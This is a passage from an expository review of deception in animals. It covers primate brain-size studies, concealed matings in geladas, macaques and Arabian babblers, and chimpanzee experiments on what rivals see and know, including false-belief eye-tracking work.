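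Dunbar also distrusts skull volumes. They exceed actual brain size by 5–10%, and published collections often take the skull from one population and the body weight from another, though weights within a species can differ by up to half. Skull volumes can still reveal a link between brain size and social life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used skull volumes for 128 species and found that switching to a diet of leaves went with smaller brains, and more complex mating systems generally with larger ones. Diet, mating system and group size together accounted for about a third of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body weight.

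Part of the difference may lie in the method. Grabowski and colleagues point out that the standard phylogenetic regression treats every species as fully adapted to its present way of life. But a monkey whose ancestors recently switched to eating leaves may still have a brain the size of a fruit-eater's. Their model estimates how fast brains adapt and accounts for how long each lineage has had its present way of life. Their results give little support to Dunbar's original correlation, though, because group size had a small negative effect, which seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives. Group size may be a poor measure of social complexity, since a large herd can have a simpler social life than a small troop with many alliances.

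### What the neocortex is for

More recent work has raised doubts about using the size of the neocortex, or of the whole brain, to measure intelligence. Much of the primate neocortex processes vision. Kossakovski (2026), in *Fossil study finds that vision—not the 'thinking' frontal lobe—drove varied brain development*, reports that the neocortex expanded largely because of vision, not because the frontal lobe grew disproportionately. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, raise the possibility that the correlation between brain size and mental ability is spurious, because brain size is also closely tied to the senses, movement and bodily regulation.

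A species' reliance on vision could even affect how much of its deception is recorded. Human observers notice tricks that involve hiding, staring and looking away, but may miss any that depend on smell, which matters more to lemurs than to monkeys. Some of the correlation between brain size and deception could therefore reflect how well people can follow what a species is doing. However, Lefebvre cites a 1997 study by Tracey Joffe and Dunbar in which group size correlated more closely with the non-visual parts of the cortex than with the visual parts. The same comparison would be worth making for deception, but nobody seems to have done it.

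Studies of other animals have not established a general link between social life and brain size. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the social brain hypothesis by comparing wild fish of the same species. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reaches the opposite conclusion for octopuses, squid and their relatives.

### Did deception enlarge the brain?

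Even if the correlation between neocortex size and deception is sound, it has more than one possible explanation. Deceivers may have left more offspring, so that selection enlarged the neocortex. Or the neocortex may have grown for another reason, such as helping primates find fruit, and later made deception possible.

Byrne's account of the result fits either explanation. In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), he argued that the rapid social learning a deceiver needs depends mainly on the neocortex. That would explain why animals with a large neocortex can deceive, but not why they have one. He nonetheless thought the result supported the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. It does so only in the sense that finding no correlation would have counted against it.

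Gorillas fit better with the idea that a large brain merely makes deception possible. Their brains are at least as large as those of chimpanzees, yet the 1988 collection had very few records of gorillas deceiving one another, perhaps because they seldom have a reason to.

Deception may also be one result of a general ability to learn and solve problems. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues compared primate species on deception, social learning, innovation, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food, such as nuts in shells). They used principal component analysis, which can show whether several measures rise and fall together on a single scale. Lefebvre reports that one such scale accounted for 65% of the variation and that all five measures were strongly related to it. If primates had evolved a separate social intelligence, deception and social learning should have formed a group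 apart from tool use and foraging, but they did not.

The same bias could affect all five measures, because people are likely to notice more clever behaviour of every kind in species they watch closely. But Reader's scale also agreed with species' performance in laboratory tests, where that bias should not arise. Orangutans are harder to explain. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, orangutans, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys account for nearly all recorded tool use in primates, yet the 1988 collection had no orangutan deceptions. This may mean little, because so few specialists were consulted, but orangutans may also be too solitary to have many occasions for deceit.

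Shultz and Dunbar found a similar grouping across 129 species, with deception linked to tool use and innovation as well as to coalitions. They accept that these behaviours draw on general abilities, but argue that social life first favoured those abilities. Stable groups appeared early in primate evolution, when primates became active by day, whereas tool use and extractive foraging appeared much later and in only a few lineages.

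The order of events is a good argument against tool use as the original cause, but a weaker one against fruit, which Grabowski and colleagues think was probably already the main food of the common ancestor of monkeys, apes and tarsiers.

Laboratory tests of self-control also support the dietary explanation. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a study by Evan MacLean and colleagues in which 567 animals from 36 species had to hold back an obvious but mistaken response. In one task, they had to reach round to the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing straight at the food inside. Species with a more varied diet did better, especially among primates, and group size did not explain the difference. Fossey's gorilla needed the same kind of restraint to sit beside the trail until the others had passed, so foraging may have selected for an ability that primates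 also use to deceive.

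## Hidden matings in geladas and macaques

The brain-size comparisons relied on incidents that observers had picked out because they looked deceptive. Studies of mating can avoid this problem because researchers can record every mating they see, hidden or not, and check whether the ones a dominant male would object to differ from the rest.

Subordinate males have the most to gain from hiding their matings, because dominant males often keep most matings to themselves and attack rivals. *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba* reports that the alpha males in two bonobo groups had fathered 9 of 11 young. A subordinate who would lose a fight can mate only if the dominant male fails to notice or arrives too late. The female also takes a risk, because the dominant male may attack them both.

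### Whether hiding is worth the risk

Suppose that a subordinate male gains 10 points from a completed mating and loses 6 if he is attacked. If the dominant male notices the mating, he breaks it up and attacks the subordinate, who gains nothing. In the open, the chance of detection is 90%. Leading the female away first cuts it to 20%, but the subordinate loses 1 point in time and missed feeding.

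| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mate in the open | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 6 | −4.4 |
| Mate in hiding | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 − 1 | 5.8 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance of detection, hiding is worth 10(1 − p) − 6p − 1, or 9 − 16p, so it beats abstaining as long as p is below about 56%. More dangerous attacks lower that limit. If being attacked meant losing 35 points, a subordinate with a 20% chance of detection would do no better by hiding than by abstaining. A dominant male whom nobody dares attack would get 10 points by mating in the open and 9 by hiding, so he has no reason to hide.

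The subordinate does not have to calculate any of this, since learning by reward could lead him to prefer hiding.

Males of some species often abstain from competing for a female. *Strategic use of male alternative reproductive tactics* (Birch, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) describes banded mongooses in Uganda. In an average group, about three males guard a female, about three others try to mate with her when the guard is distracted, and nearly 12 do neither. The sneaking males lost about as much weight as the guards but fathered fewer young, which may be why most males abstain. The sneaking males do little to conceal themselves, since they follow the guard in plain view and rely on his lapses of attention.

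### Quiet matings in geladas

Geladas are monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, closely related to baboons. According to Yandell in *Behavior Brief*, they live in units of one dominant male (the leader), one to 12 females and up to five subordinate males (the followers). Followers should find it hard to mate in secret, because the open grassland has nowhere to hide and both partners usually call loudly. These calls carry more than 30 metres, according to University of Michigan's *Secret rendezvous*. Followers still father about 17% of the young.

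In a study published in 2013, Aliza le Roux and her colleagues watched 19 units in the Simien Mountains for three years. CBS News' *How baboons keep sexual infidelity hush-hush* reports that they recorded 939 matings between leaders and their females, and 93 between females and subordinate males. The subordinates' matings were more likely when the leader was at least 65 feet (20 metres) away, and these couples were much less likely to call. Both precautions would have been useful, since a leader 20 metres away could still have heard a normal mating.

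Subordinate males had 9% of the recorded matings but fathered about twice that share of the young. The paternity figure comes from earlier research and may not describe the same units, and subordinates may also have mated at more fertile times. But observers probably missed some matings for the same reasons that leaders did. If so, the leaders' matings differed from the others even more than recorded.

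About 20% of the subordinates' matings ended with the leader rushing at the couple and trying to bite them. He seldom mated with the female afterwards, so the researchers regarded the attacks as punishment rather than direct competition for her. This inference is not safe, because a leader who interrupts a rival in time may prevent him from fathering an infant, even if the leader does not then mate himself. *Sexual Interference Behaviors in Male Adult and Subadult Tibetan Macaques (Macaca thibetana)* describes this as a possible benefit of interrupting, and adds that interrupting probably does not make subordinates less likely to mate in future. The gelada attacks had little lasting effect either, as most of the offenders soon mated again, but geladas may still have learned from them to be more careful about where and how they mated.

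A leader could avoid the problem by driving the followers out, but he would probably be worse off. According to Discover's *Why Successful Leaders Share Their Harems*, leaders who let other males into the unit stay in charge for longer and have more offspring. Males from outside the unit also threaten a leader's paternity. At Guassa, another Ethiopian site, Miller, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2021), in *Extragroup paternity in gelada monkeys, Theropithecus gelada, at Guassa, Ethiopia*, found that these males had fathered 17 of 88 young, though such cases are rare or absent in the Simien Mountains.

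### Could punishment have taught them to keep quiet?

Le Roux considered this tactical deception because the geladas kept quiet. Mating while the leader is far away could be opportunism, but a couple that suppresses its calls is acting to avoid discovery. She thought the geladas were probably taking into account what the leader could see and hear. Liesbeth Sterck, one of the researchers behind the macaque study, disagreed. She told the science news site LiveScience that the evidence was no stronger than her own from macaques, and that the geladas could simply have learned to adjust their calls.

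Sterck's explanation is enough to account for these results. If a leader hears a couple mating and attacks, both partners have a reason to be quieter next time, and attacks on one mating in five would give them many chances to learn this. They would only have to learn that noisy matings tend to lead to attacks, without knowing that the leader can hear them.

The silence may not be a precaution. Zanoli, Gamba and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-sexual multimodal communication during mating in wild geladas*, analysed 187 matings by leaders and concluded that the calls are part of an exchange between the partners. They took the male's calls as a sign of his arousal, and found that matings lasted longer when the female had called for longer beforehand. A nervous couple might therefore call less because the partners are less aroused, or because the female has less time to solicit the male. The study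 did not include followers, so applying this explanation to them is a guess.

*Oestrous females avoid mating in front of adult male bystanders* (Baniel, Delaunay and colleagues, 2019) summarises work on geladas and captive macaques as showing that females and subordinate males call more when the dominant male is out of sight. This audience effect means that subordinates are not simply quiet by nature. But it doesn't show whether they keep quiet out of caution or nervousness, since both should ease when he is gone.

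A better test would separate seeing from hearing. A leader who has just gone behind a ridge cannot see the couple but can still hear them. Geladas that understood this would stay quiet until he was out of earshot, whereas geladas that had only learned to be wary in his presence might start calling as soon as he was out of sight. Chimpanzees allow a similar test because they solicit matings with gestures, some of them audible. As *Gestural Communication and Mating Tactics in Wild Chimpanzees* points out, a dominant male who is looking the other way can detect a noisy gesture but not a silent one. A subordinate that understood this should switch to silent gestures when the dominant male is nearby with his back turned.

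### Macaques and screens

Overduin-de Vries and colleagues tested directly whether macaques use what others can see. They began with six strategies that could each result in a hidden mating:

| Strategy | What happens | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using the edge of the group | The female joins a subordinate male who is already far from the alpha male | Not tactical deception |
| Creating distance | Both partners get farther from the alpha male than usual | 1 |
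| Mating near a screen | They mate beside it, on either side | 1 |
| Mating behind a screen | They choose the side away from the alpha male | 1 |
| True hiding | They conceal their whole bodies and peek out to check on him | 1.5 |
| Concealing the plan to hide | They take a roundabout route to the screen, but only if he is watching | 2 |

Even mating behind a screen would be only level 1, because a monkey could do it by following a simple rule, such as not mating while the alpha male is in view.

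The researchers studied two captive groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques. They put two screens at a time into each enclosure so that no bystander could watch both sides of both screens at once. They moved most of the screens to prevent the monkeys from simply learning that a particular spot was safe. Some screens were opaque, others were partly or wholly transparent, and one had 51 peepholes.

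The monkeys sat on the screens and played around them, but hardly ever mated there. Among the rhesus macaques, 3 of 745 sexual interactions between females and subordinate males took place near a screen, as did 11 of 220 among the long-tailed macaques. Of these 14 interactions, 6 were on the hidden side and 8 were in the alpha male's view. When one rhesus group had two large opaque screens in place continuously for a month, 1 of 25 interactions took place near them.

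The monkeys did use distance from the alpha male. In both species, males and females were typically about five metres farther from him during sexual behaviour than at other times. The first strategy in the table therefore can't be the full explanation. Subordinate males spend much of their time at the edge of the group, but if females had simply come to them there, the males would have been no farther from the alpha than usual.

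The researchers concluded that couples actively moved away from the alpha male. However, they had recorded the monkeys' positions but not their movements, so some couples may have waited until he wandered off. The result fits level 1 because a monkey could learn to do either from earlier attacks or interruptions. It would only need to notice that matings go better when he is far away, and the habit would work whether distance made the monkey harder to see or harder to reach.

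Level 1.5 would require some sign that the monkeys took account of his line of sight, and the screens gave them an easy way to show it. In the wild, such signs can be misleading, because the farther a couple goes, the more likely a bush or slope is to block the view. Monkeys that only know to move away will therefore often end up well hidden. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues suspect this explains some field reports of macaques mating behind cover, though it doesn't fit Kummer's hamadryas female, who moved only about two metres.

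The results with the screens do not rule out visual perspective taking in macaques. In an earlier experiment by the same group, long-tailed macaques competing for food took account of what a rival could see. Hiding a mating may be harder because two animals have to conceal themselves at once. The monkeys may also have had too little experience with the screens to discover that they were useful.

Alternatively, the macaques may not have been motivated enough. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues thought this unlikely because alpha males in their earlier work on rhesus macaques had reacted aggressively to about half of visible matings, similar to the 52% of visible attempts to snatch food that met with aggression. But the food figure comes from long-tailed macaques, whose alpha males reacted aggressively to only a quarter of visible matings. Long-tailed macaques, the species that had shown perspective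 taking, therefore faced aggression about half as often when mating as when taking food, and so had less reason to hide.

An unpublished experiment that Overduin-de Vries and colleagues mention also suggests that motivation matters. Long-tailed macaques at first tended to mate behind screens but then stopped, probably because they found that a wire mesh kept the alpha male from reaching them. If so, they didn't mind if he saw them as long as he couldn't interfere.

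### Dominant animals that hide

If fear of a superior explains hidden matings, animals with no superior should mate openly. Chacma baboons roughly fit this prediction. In Namibia, Baniel and colleagues found another adult male within five metres of a fertile female in 18% of routine checks, but in only 3 of the 173 matings that females initiated. Males guarding a female, which had less to fear from rivals, did not avoid mating when other males were close. Female chacma baboons call loudly at almost every mating, so they were not keeping their matings secret, but they seem to have wanted other males out of reach.

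Arabian babblers, small desert birds, do not fit the prediction. They live in groups in which a dominant pair produces about 95% of the young and the other members help raise them. *Why hide?* (Ben Mocha, Mundry and Pika, 2018) reports 56 mating attempts in an Israeli nature reserve, 41 of them by dominant males. The birds hid every attempt from the other adults by going more than 100 metres away, getting behind vegetation, or both.

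The babblers also hid their courtship. A babbler invites a partner to mate by holding up an object, such as a stick or a piece of eggshell, and no other adult was in a position to see any of the 64 invitations. If the rest of the group was feeding on one side of a bush, for example, the bird would go round to the other side to signal. The birds relied on cover more when the group was close. The macaques did not show this flexible use of cover, but a babbler could achieve much of it by following a simple rule of keeping the others out of its own sight. Ben Mocha and colleagues leave open whether babblers can tell their own view from another bird's.

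Fear of a superior adequately explains why subordinate babblers hid, because higher-ranking males did break up their matings. It cannot explain why the dominant pair hid. Predators are not a good explanation either, because every mating site had protective cover within 10 metres and the birds used it only about half the time. Dominant males never courted in front of subordinates, which they should have done if they sought privacy to show off their power over the others, as an older theory held.

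Ben Mocha and colleagues suggest that dominant babblers hide their matings to keep the peace. The dominant pair depends on helpers that it prevents from mating, and seeing a mating might provoke the helpers to fight or leave. The researchers proposed this only after other explanations had failed, so it needs testing on other species. They predict that dominant animals will also hide their matings in other species where a few individuals monopolise mating but depend on the rest for help, and they suggest studying Florida scrub jays and pygmy marmosets.

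They also rely on the fact that subordinates never attacked a mating pair, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody saw what a subordinate would do if the pair carried on in front of it. A subordinate turned up during the dominant pair's courtship or mating nine times. Eight times the pair noticed and stopped at once, and the other time a male watched unnoticed through a bush. The loser of a fight between male babblers is usually evicted (Learn 2018), so even a dominant male sure of winning could lose a helper. That risk would give the male in the invented example a reason to hide after all, even though nobody could punish him.

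Walter Koenig studied acorn woodpeckers for about four decades and could not remember seeing them mate. He gave Learn a different explanation, that females may hide their matings so that males cannot tell who fathered the young. Ben Mocha doubts that this applies to babblers, because the females mate with subordinates only after they have finished laying.

Humans also hide matings that nobody would punish. In *Why do human and non-human species conceal mating?*, Ben Mocha (2020) drew on more than 4,572 ethnographies from 249 cultures and found that the preference for privacy is widespread. In a preliminary analysis for his doctoral thesis, *Social cognition and social behaviour in cooperatively breeding Arabian babblers* (2020), he also found that how far couples conceal sex is associated with how sexually exclusive they are, as his explanation predicts. However, cultures that value exclusivity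 may also be stricter about sex in general, which could produce the same association.

The dominant babblers probably do not deceive anyone. Ben Mocha told Learn that their behaviour is "mostly about concealing the stimulus, and not the fact that it happens". If the helpers know that the pair mates, they have not misread anything, and the pair's behaviour is closer to privacy than to tactical deception. A subordinate's secret mating is different, because it succeeds only if the dominant male does not find out in time to stop it.

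## Chimpanzees competing for food

Long-tailed macaques seldom used a screen to hide their matings, although they had taken account of a rival's view when competing for food. Food contests are also easier to control than matings, because the experimenter decides which animals see where the food is. Most of what researchers know about deception in chimpanzees comes from such contests.

### Belle and Rock

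In the early 1970s, Emil Menzel studied a group of young chimpanzees in a large outdoor enclosure. *Chimpanzee Thought Transfer* (Hunt, 2020) describes how Menzel walked one chimpanzee around the enclosure, out of sight of the rest, hiding food as they went, and then returned the chimpanzee to the group.

One of the informed chimpanzees, Belle, at first led the others straight to the food. Then Rock, a stronger male, stopped sharing it. Belle began sitting on the food until he left, but Rock learned to push her off and search underneath. She then sat farther and farther from it and moved only when he looked elsewhere. Rock started looking away or even walking off, then turning suddenly and running at her just as she uncovered the food. Belle sometimes led the group in the wrong direction and doubled back while Rock was searching. When Menzel hid an extra piece away from the main store, Belle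 led Rock to it and ran for the rest while he ate.

Dennett thought the sign of an intelligent deceiver was a change of tactics in response to the victim's countermeasures. Belle and Rock both did this, but each changed tactics after the old ones had failed, and an animal that learns by reward would do that too. Rock may have wanted Belle to believe that he had lost interest, which would be level 2, or he may only have noticed that she headed for the food whenever his back was turned.

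Researchers in Kyoto later tried a similar experiment with pairs. They hid a banana in one of five containers while one chimpanzee watched and the other could see only that she was watching. On the 24th day the informed chimpanzee, Chloe, was walking straight towards the banana when she saw the dominant chimpanzee, Pendesa, running at her. Chloe stopped about six metres short and turned towards an empty container. Pendesa caught up, threatened her, and went to look in the empty container. Chloe then turned back and took the banana.

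This looks like a feint, and the researchers recorded Chloe making misleading detours on five of the pair's 34 days. But a subordinate has good reason to turn aside when a dominant animal runs at her, even if she isn't trying to deceive it. If Chloe meant to mislead Pendesa, she should have headed specifically for empty containers, not just away from Pendesa. Five detours are too few to tell whether she did. In three of the five pairs the researchers tried, the two chimpanzees avoided each other altogether.

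### Misdirecting a trainer

In 1979 Guy Woodruff and David Premack tried to produce deception in the laboratory. A young chimpanzee saw someone hide food in one of two containers that it could not reach. A trainer who did not know where the food was then came in and looked for it, guided by the chimpanzee's behavior. A cooperative trainer gave the chimpanzee any food he found. A competitive trainer, dressed differently, kept any food he found, but if he chose the empty container, the chimpanzee got the food.

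At first the four chimpanzees revealed the food's location to both trainers. They learned to withhold their cues from the competitive trainer, and some eventually pointed him to the wrong container. This took scores of trials, and in each one the chimpanzee either won or lost the food.

A chimpanzee that understood what the trainer would believe should have needed far fewer trials. After so much practice, a chimpanzee could succeed at level 1, by following a rule such as "when the man in those clothes comes in, point to the other container".

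Slow learning does not prove that the chimpanzees had only such a rule, because chimpanzees find it hard to point away from food. In later experiments by Sally Boysen, chimpanzees received the larger of two piles of sweets only if they pointed to the smaller one. They kept pointing to the larger pile, trial after trial, and so received the smaller one. Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees might therefore have understood the competitive trainer some time before they could stop themselves from helping him.

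### What a rival can see

By the late 1990s, chimpanzees had done poorly in several tests that required them to ask people for food or follow people's hints. Brian Hare, Josep Call and their colleagues suspected that the cooperative setting was the problem, since chimpanzees normally compete for food that one animal can monopolise. So they designed a contest between two chimpanzees.

A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a small barrier where only the subordinate could see it. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) reported in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* that dominants took virtually all the food they could see and reach, so a subordinate had good reason to go for the hidden piece. Subordinates did get the hidden piece more often.

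The subordinates might have been avoiding whichever piece the dominant was moving towards. To rule this out, the researchers gave the subordinate a small head start, so that she had to choose before the dominant came in. In some trials they also kept the dominant's door closed while the subordinate chose. Subordinates still preferred the hidden piece. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, adds that the preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent. A chimpanzee that liked eating beside a barrier, or expected it to slow the dominant down, should have preferred the piece behind the transparent barrier too.

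Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy and Daniel Povinelli could not reproduce the central result in the eight experiments they report in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (2002). They tested seven chimpanzees, six of which served as subordinates. Like Hare's chimpanzees, these six usually ended up with the hidden piece, but that may be mainly because the dominant comes in, takes the piece she can see and leaves the other behind. The subordinate's first choice is better evidence. In the main experiment, three of the six more often reached first for the hidden piece, and the other three for the visible one.

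Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also criticised how the original researchers had measured first choices. Two experimenters had agreed on which piece the subordinate seemed to be heading for when she was halfway there, but they had no video to check their judgement. In the new experiments, chimpanzees often walked right over a piece of food on the way to the rival's door, so a chimpanzee heading towards a piece had not necessarily chosen it.

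They then tested another explanation, that subordinate chimpanzees prefer food next to something solid because they have long experience of feeding along walls, out of a dominant's way. They turned the barrier sideways so that both animals could fully see the food beside it. Five of the six subordinates still reached for that piece first more often than for the one in the open, compared with four when the barrier hid the food.

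These numbers are too small to settle much. If six animals each had an even chance of leaning either way, at least five would lean the same way 22% of the time. The preference for the sideways barrier also did not persist when the researchers repeated the test. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli concluded that neither explanation accounted for their results. They also noticed that one subordinate, Brandy, often watched aggressive rivals through the door and seemed to reach for the food when they looked away. The camera angle prevented them from measuring this behaviour, which was the kind at issue in the dispute.

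Their room was smaller than the original and, because of an error in a draft they had received from Hare's team, the pieces of food were closer together. In 2007 the original group, by then in Leipzig, found that the arrangement of the space affected whether subordinates went for the hidden piece. They suggested that the intensity of competition affected which strategy a chimpanzee used. For example, if a dominant can easily reach both pieces, hiding one from her does not make it much safer.

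This answer is reasonable, and it restored the original finding. It also makes the claim harder to refute, because researchers can blame almost any failure on the layout unless they have predicted in advance which layouts should work.

Experiments with monkeys show that an animal can prefer hidden food without taking another's perspective, which is why the transparent barrier was so important. Krachun (2009) reports that capuchins in the same kind of contest gave no sign of knowing what a dominant could see. Marmosets did prefer the hidden food, but showed no understanding that an opaque barrier blocks another individual's view.

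### What a rival has seen

The next experiments, reported in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001), concerned knowledge. They used one piece of fruit and two cloth bags as barriers. The fruit was always on the subordinate's side of a bag, so the dominant could never see it at the moment of choice. The researchers varied whether the dominant had watched the experimenter hide the fruit.

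In one condition, the dominant chimpanzee's door was closed while the experimenter hid the fruit. In another, she watched the hiding, but the experimenter then closed her door and moved the fruit behind the other bag. The researchers compared each condition with trials in which the dominant had seen everything. The subordinate always saw the whole procedure, including whether the dominant's door was open. In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched the hiding with another dominant that had not.

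Nine subordinates took part in the first experiment and eight in the second. The table leaves out animals whose scores did not differ between the two kinds of trial:

| Compared with a dominant that knew where the fruit was | Subordinates that got more fruit | Subordinates that held back less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dominant had seen nothing | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| The dominant had not seen the fruit move | 8 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
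| A new dominant replaced the one that had watched | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 |

If each animal had been equally likely to score higher in either condition, the chance of all eight scoring in the predicted direction would have been 1 in 256. The subordinates did not improve over the sessions, so they were probably not learning the answer during the experiment. On some trials with a knowledgeable dominant, a subordinate sat in her own cage for the full 30 seconds and stared at the closed door opposite.

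The amount of fruit is the weaker measure, for much the same reason as in the earlier experiments. The bags were only a metre from the dominant's door and two metres from the subordinate's, so a dominant that knew where the fruit was could go straight to it. One that didn't know might try the wrong bag first. Subordinates would then get more fruit when competing against ignorant rivals, even if they had no idea who knew what.

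How often subordinates held back is better evidence, because they decided that before the dominant came in. On this measure, the difference was statistically significant only when the dominant had seen nothing. Hare and colleagues considered another possible explanation for that difference, that a dominant peering under her door during the hiding frightened the subordinate. They rejected it because a dominant that watched the hiding but missed the move would have been just as frightening, yet subordinates also got more fruit when competing with her. That argument relies on the amount of fruit they got, which is the weaker measure. When the dominant had missed the move, six of seven subordinates changed how often they held back in the predicted direction, which is suggestive but could be chance.

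In a third experiment, the researchers hid two pieces of fruit, and the dominant knew about only one. The subordinates showed no reliable preference for the piece the dominant didn't know about. By then, eight of the ten dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag she approached. Hare and colleagues point out that what a dominant has seen makes little difference if it follows the subordinate anyway. They also say that keeping track of two pieces may have been too much for the subordinates.

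Further support came from Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), who had chimpanzees take turns with a rival at choosing between containers. The chimpanzees took account of which food the rival had seen someone hide. Six-year-old children could also do this but, unlike the chimpanzees, they could allow for a rival who was mistaken about where the food was.

### Hiding from people

In all these contests the experimenters did the hiding. In 2006 Hare's team gave eight chimpanzees the chance to conceal their own approach to food. Each chimpanzee could take food from a person who would pull it away if he saw the animal coming. From their first trials the chimpanzees tended to choose a route he could not see, sometimes making a detour. This is better evidence than Woodruff and Premack's because the chimpanzees did not need scores of trials to learn the behavior.

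In a second experiment by the Leipzig group, the chimpanzee could approach the person's booth unseen but then had to reach for the food through one of two tunnels. It preferred an opaque tunnel to a clear one. When both were clear and the person was looking away, it preferred a silent tunnel to one that made a loud noise.

Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found in *Chimpanzees do not take into account what others can hear* that chimpanzees did not show the same concern for noise when competing with one another. If chimpanzees had a general understanding that others perceive things, it should apply to hearing as well as sight. They may know more about sight than about hearing, or a quiet approach may be of little use against a chimpanzee that is about to enter the room anyway.

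Rhesus monkeys seem to take account of both what a competitor can see and what he can hear. On the island of Cayo Santiago, off Puerto Rico, Jonathan Flombaum and Laurie Santos let free-ranging monkeys steal a grape from one of two people. The monkeys chose the person who could not see them, even when the two people differed only in where their eyes were pointing. Santos and other colleagues later offered food in a noisy box and a silent one. The monkeys preferred the silent box when the person was looking down but not when he was already watching them, a pattern that a simple dislike of noise would not easily explain.

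Santino, the dominant male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, made his own hiding places. He had collected stones to throw at visitors since 1997. On the first day with visitors in 2010, he charged about with pieces of concrete in his hand, and three times the guide moved the group back before he could throw. When the group returned three hours later, he strolled towards them, stopped to pick up an apple, took a bite, then suddenly threw at them.

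The next day he carried a heap of hay to the edge of his island, put concrete under it and sat beside it until the visitors came back. Osvath and Karvonen (2012) report in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* that he later used other heaps of hay, two logs and a rock in the same way. Observers recovered 46 unused projectiles that season, 35 of them from hiding places. He never displayed aggressively before throwing hidden projectiles, but he did on seven of the eight occasions when the projectiles were in plain view.

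Critics of the earlier reports had objected that nobody saw how Santino began storing stones, so he might have discovered it by accident. This objection applies less to the hay, because observers saw what was probably the first heap. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Osvath and Karvonen treat the 46 pieces as separate choices, although Santino left them in batches, with 15 pieces under just six heaps, and handled projectiles on only seven days that season. All the evidence also comes from one animal.

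Santino may have planned an ambush without thinking about what the visitors would believe. He had seen that they backed away when he displayed and when he held a stone. Osvath and Karvonen accept that he could have relied on an understanding of lines of gaze, in which case the deception would be level 1.5 at most.

### Rules about behaviour and rules about minds

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that none of these experiments could show that chimpanzees think about minds, however well the researchers ran them. Nobody can observe another animal's knowledge directly. A chimpanzee that thinks about it must infer it from something observable, such as the direction the rival was facing while someone hid the food. But a chimpanzee that notices this can predict the rival's behaviour without the inference:

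| | What the subordinate notices | What she infers about the rival's mind | What she expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule about behaviour | The rival was facing the food when it went behind the bag | Nothing | The rival will go to that bag |
| Rule about minds | The rival was facing the food when it went behind the bag | The rival saw the food and knows where it is | The rival will go to that bag |

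The subordinate would stay away under either rule, so her staying away cannot show which one she uses. The rule about behaviour can also account for what she does when one dominant replaces another, as long as she remembers which individual was facing the food. It can even account for the transparent barrier test, if she knows from experience that rivals take food when nothing opaque stands between their eyes and the food. The rules Penn and Povinelli had in mind are general, and applying one to a new situation may take a good deal of reasoning, so they were not proposing that chimpanzees are stupid.

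Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that such explanations tend to be ad hoc. Each new experiment needs another rule, and there is rarely evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn it. Whiten's earlier point that separate rules would be unwieldy also counts against them. If there are five signs that another animal can see something, and four ways a chimpanzee might respond, linking every sign directly to every response takes 20 rules. If all the signs lead to a single idea, "he can see it", which then leads to the responses, nine links are enough.

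Assuming an intermediate idea does simplify the explanation, but it doesn't establish what that idea is. It could be "he can see it" or "he has a clear line to it", and the second is a fact about bodies and obstacles. Bennett made the same point about Kummer's baboon. Call takes a middle position. He thinks that chimpanzees form general knowledge about seeing and can apply it in new situations, without any insight into what seeing is like for someone else.

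To decide between the competing explanations, researchers need a case in which neither the rival's appearance nor its past behaviour gives the answer. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, another psychologist, suggested one in 2003. A chimpanzee would wear two pairs of goggles of different colours, only one of which it could see through, and then meet people wearing them. Because it would never have seen how anyone behaves in these goggles, it could know which person was unable to see only by drawing on its own experience. The idea is much the same as Gallup's blindfolded baboon, and a test with ravens and a peephole follows similar logic.

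Karg (2015) describes an experiment in which some infants wore opaque blindfolds and others wore trick blindfolds they could see through. When a blindfolded adult then turned towards an object, the infants who had worn opaque blindfolds followed her gaze less than the others did. In the chimpanzee version, the chimpanzees first learned from close up which of two screens they could see through. During the test, both screens looked opaque from where the chimpanzees sat. The chimpanzees failed to use what they had learned when they only had to follow a person's gaze, but succeeded when they had to take food without the person seeing.

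A sceptic could still argue that the chimpanzee may have learned that nobody, itself included, can respond to things behind one of the screens, and applied that fact about behaviour to the person. But this would require the chimpanzee to extend a rule from its own experience to someone else's, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by taking another's perspective.

### False beliefs

Not knowing where food is differs from being wrong about where it is. In the 2001 experiments, a dominant that had not seen the fruit being moved presumably thought it was still behind the first bag. The subordinate did not need to represent that mistake, only that the dominant had not seen the fruit in its new place. Hare and colleagues therefore did not claim that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. The chimpanzees that Kaminski's team tested later could not make use of a rival's false beliefs.

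Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and their colleagues got a different result in 2016 by measuring where apes looked instead of what they chose. They showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In one film, a person in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man goes to fetch a stick, and his attacker slips away while he is gone. The man then comes back to take revenge. An eye tracker recorded which haystack the apes looked at before he struck.

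The attacker was in neither haystack, so the apes could not get the right answer by looking at where he really was. The researchers also varied his movements, so that the right answer was sometimes his first hiding place and sometimes his last. More apes looked first at the haystack where the man wrongly believed his attacker was.

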